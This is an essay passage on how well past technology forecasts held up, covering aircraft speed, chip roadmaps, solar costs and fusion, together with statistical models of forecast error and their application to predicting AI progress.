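The value of r is hard to estimate, but it should depend on how many people are looking for a new method. Bar-Hillel estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked full-time on machine translation worldwide at the end of 1958. Far more people work on AI in 2026, and AI systems now do some of the research. This is a reason to expect limits to be overcome faster than they were in the 1960s, although the best-known remaining limits may have lasted because they are unusually hard.

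The kind of limit also matters. Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier to progress in AI:

- Turing barriers, which no computer can ever pass
- Theory barriers, where nobody yet knows how to solve the problem
- Economic barriers, where the solution costs too much
- People barriers, where too few people have the skills to develop the ideas

After 1965, chess mostly faced economic barriers, and a forecaster who knew how fast computing was getting cheaper could have estimated roughly when they would be overcome. The pen sentence faced a theory barrier, which allowed no such calculation, so Yngve was right to call the date anybody's guess. Self-driving cars faced both kinds of barrier, and both were harder to overcome because driving requires a low error rate.

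Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who refused to accept that nobody can turn lead into gold by chemical means. He was careful to limit the claim to chemistry. In 1980 physicists used a particle accelerator to turn tiny amounts of bismuth into gold, at a cost far above the gold's value. Centuries of failure had been excellent evidence against every chemical method, but not against nuclear methods, which did not exist in the alchemists' time.

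## Earlier forecasts that rested on a trend

Trend-based forecasts have a mixed record too. Extrapolating the cost of products already on sale has usually worked better than asking experts. Performance trends have been less dependable, and one of the best known stopped even though engineers had solved many of the problems that threatened it.

| Trend | How long it held | What happened next | Main reason |
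|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of aircraft | About 1903 to the 1960s | No faster aircraft came into general use | Missiles, cost and noise |
| Clock speed of processors | 1970s to about 2005 | Growth became very slow | Heat |
| Triple product of magnetic fusion machines | Late 1960s to the late 1990s | Hardly any growth for decades | The next machine was huge and expensive |
| Price of solar modules | Since the 1950s | No lasting break so far | Mass production |

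### Envelope curves and aircraft speed

In the 1960s Robert Ayres, a physicist who became an economist, argued that forecasters should follow a function, such as moving people quickly, rather than a single device, such as the piston engine. People who study one device see its obstacles clearly but tend to miss its successor. A device's performance typically rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. In Ayres's method, the *envelope curve*, the forecaster plots this curve for each successive device and draws one smooth curve along the tops of them all. Hetman (1977) wrote in *Methods of Technological Forecasting* that the method's main advantage is avoiding the levelling off that appears in forecasts restricted to one technology.

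Suppose each new kind of engine makes vehicles ten times faster over 20 years, but by the end of that period speed is rising only 2% a year. A forecast based on the current engine would be a gain of about 50% over the next 20 years, while extending the envelope curve would give another tenfold gain. The right answer depends on whether a new kind of engine arrives, and extending the curve means assuming that one will. In *Turning point* (Ayres, 2006), Ayres recalls defending this assumption by arguing from inertia that the future is more likely to continue past trends than not.

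Engineers' own forecasts seemed to support him. Clauser (1967) wrote in *Conservatives* that engineers' past technical predictions had proved too cautious. Clauser's explanation was that engineers' immediate problems look so formidable that they "conjure up visions of a natural barrier ahead". Clauser's first example was the speed of aircraft, which stopped rising soon afterward.

Aircraft speeds rose quickly in the 1950s. Test pilots first passed Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, in 1953, and Milburn Apt passed Mach 3 in 1956, according to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*. The United States then planned a bomber, an interceptor and an airliner that would all fly at around Mach 3, but none of them entered service. The White House reduced the bomber to a prototype in 1959. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, refused to spend the money Congress had voted for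 the interceptor. The House of Representatives rejected the airliner by 215 votes to 204 in March 1971. Concorde, a slower British and French design, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service.

A forecaster who looked only at the technical obstacles would have been too pessimistic about supersonic aircraft. In the mid-1950s designers saw no way to build a bomber that could fly faster than sound all the way to Moscow and back, because shock waves caused too much drag. Then two government researchers, Alfred Eggers and Clarence Syvertson, showed that a suitably shaped aircraft could get extra lift from its own shock wave. Boeing's designers distrusted the idea and lost the contract. Lockheed had to build its SR-71 spy plane out of titanium because parts of it would get hotter than 600°F. Panels welded in summer fell apart, which Lockheed traced to chlorine in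 the local tap water. The finished plane routinely flew above Mach 3.

The trend ended mostly because too few people wanted to pay for faster aircraft. Missiles could do the bomber's job, and in 1960 an anti-aircraft missile shot down an American spy plane flying at the altitude planned for the bomber. The airliner's sonic boom was also a problem. The chairman of American Airlines admitted that a midnight flight from New York to California would wake ten million people.

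The envelope curve did much better as a forecast of record speeds. The record for a piloted craft rose from 700 miles an hour in 1947 to nearly 2,100 in 1956. Growth at that rate would have brought it to about 10,000 by 1969, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached almost 25,000 that year. Rockets had taken over, as the method assumes a new technology will. But they didn't take over passenger travel between cities. Ivan Seeking, in *Did 1966 Predictions About 2000 Come True?*, quotes a magazine article predicting that ballistic rockets would take people anywhere on Earth in 40 minutes. Whether the speed trend continued in the 1960s therefore depends on whether the forecaster was tracking record speeds or passenger travel.

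Hetman was also doubtful because writers on envelope curves had been using the same examples for a decade. One was a chart that started with express trains and continued past the rockets of the day to interstellar spacecraft.

Ayres later paid more attention to obstacles. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) describes progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. For example, seventeenth-century scientists knew that sailors needed a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb, but nobody could easily make good enough steel for its spring until Benjamin Huntsman developed a new process in the 1740s. Ayres thought that experts can often identify such a barrier correctly, but that the date of the breakthrough is very hard to predict.

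By 2006 he had become pessimistic about economic growth because energy was no longer getting cheaper and engines and power stations were improving more slowly. He thought American growth was almost certainly slowing and "could soon cease altogether". Growth did slow, but the American economy was about 40% larger in 2024 than in 2006. Like the critics of early machine translation, he identified a real problem but overestimated its effect.

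### Chip roadmaps with no known solutions

The semiconductor industry used to publish its trend forecast and its list of obstacles in the same tables. Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From the 1990s, industry committees drew up roadmaps of what manufacturers would have to achieve each year to keep up that pace. According to Semiconductor Digest, the 1999 roadmap marked a target white if a solution existed, yellow if companies were working on one, and red if nobody knew of any.

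The next full edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors put most of the red targets within five years. Engineers called these targets red bricks, and together they formed a "red brick wall". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) also defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research, which is closer to how the industry treated them.

There seems to be no published count of how many red bricks the industry got past, but it clearly got past enough to keep shrinking transistors. Intel's Pentium 4, from 2000, had about 194,000 transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, had about 25 million, going by the figures in *Looking to the Future*. That is a doubling every 2.2 years. Memory chips did better than planned. Kahng's slides list a 2014 target of 35 nanometres for the spacing of the chips' finest lines, and Samsung began mass-producing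 20-nanometre memory that year.

People had also predicted a limit long before the roadmaps. In a talk described in a National Academies report, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments recalled that engineers were already predicting the limits of optical methods when he joined the company. The smallest features were then about 2 microns (2,000 nanometres) across.

Processor clock speeds grew more slowly than forecast. According to Kahng, the 2001 semiconductor roadmap projected that they would double about every three years until 2010 and then about every five years, up to 20 gigahertz. The leading desktop processors of 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz.

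The problem was heat. A chip's power is roughly proportional to

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers halve the width of a transistor. Four fit where one did, each with half the capacitance, and they can switch twice as fast. If the voltage also halves, power stays the same, since 4 × ½ × ¼ × 2 = 1. If the voltage doesn't change, power quadruples. By the mid-2000s engineers could hardly lower the voltage further because the transistors leaked too much current, so they stopped raising the frequency.

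IEEE's *2023IRDS Perspectives* (2023), from the roadmap's successor, shows that processors reached a power limit and that graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, later returned performance to its historical trend. Forecasters who use an envelope curve assume this kind of recovery will happen. But graphics chips only help with work that can be split into many parallel calculations, such as training neural networks. Many ordinary programs can't be split this way.

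A long exponential trend is often made up of many shorter, overlapping curves, as *The real cost of sequencing* points out for computer hardware. It also notes that chip companies used Moore's law to plan their research. The law was therefore partly a target, which companies spent enough to meet. For such a trend, a known obstacle may be a better guide to where companies will spend next than to where progress will stop.

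### Testing trends on past data

Famous cases like these can't show how often trends continue. Hindcasts are better for that, because they apply one rule to many technologies and count the errors.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as accurate. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each year of the forecast, so the error itself grows faster than linearly with time.

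The two laws are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11% a year, and both laws fit. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested the two laws and found that Wright's law was only slightly better and that they usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

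Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts should miss. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured against the estimated size of a yearly shock, is

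((m − 1) / (m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ represents new shocks that accumulate during the forecast, which no amount of past data can remove. The τ²/m represents the error in estimating the drift, which shrinks as the record gets longer. Taking the square root gives the typical error, in units of one yearly shock:

| Years of past data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
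|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested a formula for the size of forecast errors on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and beer. At each point in a technology's history, they used only the previous few years to forecast all the later ones, which gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast period and shrank with more past data, about as the formula predicts. But they were about 1.4 times as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. More than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

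The model can also be used to calculate how much one bad year should change a forecast. Under a random walk, a shock is permanent and also slightly changes the estimated drift, so a shock of size n moves the forecast for τ years ahead by n × (1 + τ/m), where m is the number of years used to estimate the drift. Suppose a cost falls by about 10% a year for 16 years and then doesn't fall for a year. The forecast for five years later should rise by about 14%. If the trend had ended and the cost stayed flat, it would by then be about 82% higher than the original forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the bad year moves the forecast only about a fifth of the way towards a complete stall.

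With just five years of data, the same bad year would move it a third of the way. A forecaster who instead fits a straight line to all the data and expects the cost to return to that line would barely change the forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short periods. A disappointing year for a whole trend therefore justifies a real but limited change in the forecast, and a failure on one task justifies a smaller change because it is only a small part of such a year.

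### Solar power and expert caution

A solar module cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents per watt in 2013. From 1980 to 2013 the price fell by about 10% a year, but in the early 2000s it stayed well above the trend for several years.

From these data, Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would probably keep falling at the same rate, with about a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their model gives a central forecast for 2024 of about 27 cents, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28. By late 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents, or roughly 7 cents in 2013 dollars. The price had fallen further than the central forecast but was still within the range.

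Energy models projected much slower progress. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from these models of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is the difference between a 23% drop and an 80% drop. Way's team preferred forecasts based on past trends, with error ranges that they had tested on more than 50 technologies. They concluded that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting the climate damage it would avoid.

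Extrapolation has also done well beyond solar power, which is a favourable case for trends. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared forecasts from expert surveys and from simple cost models with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models did better overall. A recent paper, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, cites this result and adds that experts are especially poor at estimating the cost of new technologies. Both methods underestimated progress on almost every technology, though, so extrapolating past trends also produced cost forecasts that were too high in a period when governments were supporting clean energy. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

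Experts can also be too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They mention vested interest and herding as possible sources of bias in expert opinion. The actual cost had been rising, so extending the trend would have given a closer forecast. Experts wrongly expected both technologies to depart from their past trends, with nuclear costs dropping below trend and solar costs falling more slowly than before.

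Experts can still improve a forecast if forecasters ask them about something they can judge. The geothermal paper describes a method by Katrin Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much it has to be customized for each customer, then used the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost would fall. In tests on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

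*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) suggests a similar division of labour for technology forecasts in general. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

### Fusion, and what the datasets leave out

Fusion research had a trend as impressive as Moore's law until the late 1990s. To produce useful energy, a fusion machine has to keep its fuel dense and hot enough for long enough. Physicists multiply the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat, and call the result the *triple product*. From the late 1960s, the best triple product achieved in magnetic machines doubled roughly every two years.

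Japan's JT-60U set the record in the 1990s. A plasma that keeps itself hot would have needed a value about two to four times as high, or one to two doublings. Someone extrapolating the trend in 1998 would therefore have expected a machine to reach that level by about 2002. None had done so 20 years later. The next big step was ITER, an international reactor in France that costs tens of billions of dollars and is not due to begin research until 2034.

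Progress didn't stop altogether. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) now plot this ratio of energy out to energy in alongside the triple product. The best magnetic result, at Europe's JET in 1997, was about 0.67, so it took 25 years to raise the ratio by a factor of 2.3. The laser ratio doesn't count the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity that the lasers used. A new technology did continue the curve, as Ayres would have expected, but about two decades late, and it is still far from running a power station.

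Particle accelerators had a similar history. In *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?*, Panofsky (1983) showed that their energy had grown exponentially and wondered how long this could last. The Tevatron reached 1.8 trillion electronvolts in 1986. The Large Hadron Collider reached 13.6 trillion in 2022, less than eight times as much after 36 years. In both fields, each further step came to require one enormous machine, so a single delay or cancellation could stall the trend for decades. The United States cancelled a larger collider in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it. Solar companies, by contrast, make millions of modules a year and can try an improvement on the next batch.

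The main weakness of the cost hindcasts is that they tend to leave out technologies that haven't reached the market. Fusion doesn't appear in any of them, because nobody has yet sold electricity from it. Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies mostly by whether data were available, and people rarely collect decades of prices for a product that was never sold. Even for established technologies, the National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) found that reliable records were often missing.

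Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that had shown no significant improvement. This was reasonable for a study of how improving technologies progress, but they used each technology's whole record to decide. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which technologies to drop. They report that their basic results hardly changed when they varied which data they included. That check can't cover technologies for which no data exist, so the hindcasts probably make trends look somewhat safer than they are.

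Some trends are also more regular than others. *Dynamics of technological development in the energy sector*, by Farmer and Trancik, found much steadier progress in wind and solar power than in nuclear fission or natural gas. They attribute this partly to gas's dependence on a scarce resource and partly to pressures other than cost.

### How much of this applies to AI

Designers of supersonic bombers, chip engineers and energy modellers understood their immediate problems better than outsiders did, but many were too pessimistic about solving them. This is the strongest parallel with AI forecasting, because somebody who studies why current models misread clocks is in much the same position. Their knowledge helps them judge what kind of problem it is, but a trend is probably a better guide to how long it will last.

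The formula for forecast errors should apply at least roughly to AI. METR's time horizons go back to a model from 2019, which gives about seven years of data. With a record that short, the formula implies that a five-year forecast would typically miss by 2.7 times as much as a one-year forecast, even if the underlying process stayed the same.

AI is also improving much faster than anything in the hindcasts. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing had the fastest-falling cost, at about 57% a year, while METR's latest estimate is that time horizons grow tenfold each year. Technologies that improved faster also had larger random shocks, with about three quarters of a point more variation for each extra point of yearly improvement. Nobody knows whether this relationship holds for AI, but it is a reason to use wide error ranges.

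Costs have a natural unit, such as dollars per watt, while AI capability, as Lewis argued, has none. The contrast is only partial, since Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, whose quality improved greatly as their prices fell. Still, the hindcasts of cost are less direct evidence about AI scores than about the price of running a model of a given ability, which has a unit.

Even if trends in general have a good record, a forecaster still has to decide which curve to extend. In *The structure of technological learning*, equally defensible models of the cost of hydrogen equipment gave very different forecasts, even with the same assumed rate of learning. Moss found the same problem with METR's data.

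The trends that broke give forecasters a reason to watch the cost of further progress. Aircraft speed stopped rising when governments and airlines would not pay for faster planes, and magnetic fusion stalled while the field waited for one expensive machine. AI companies can release several models a year, so they are more like solar manufacturers, but their largest training runs and data centres cost more each time. If the cost of the next step grows faster than what customers will pay for it, the trend could slow even while researchers are still fixing failures at the usual rate.
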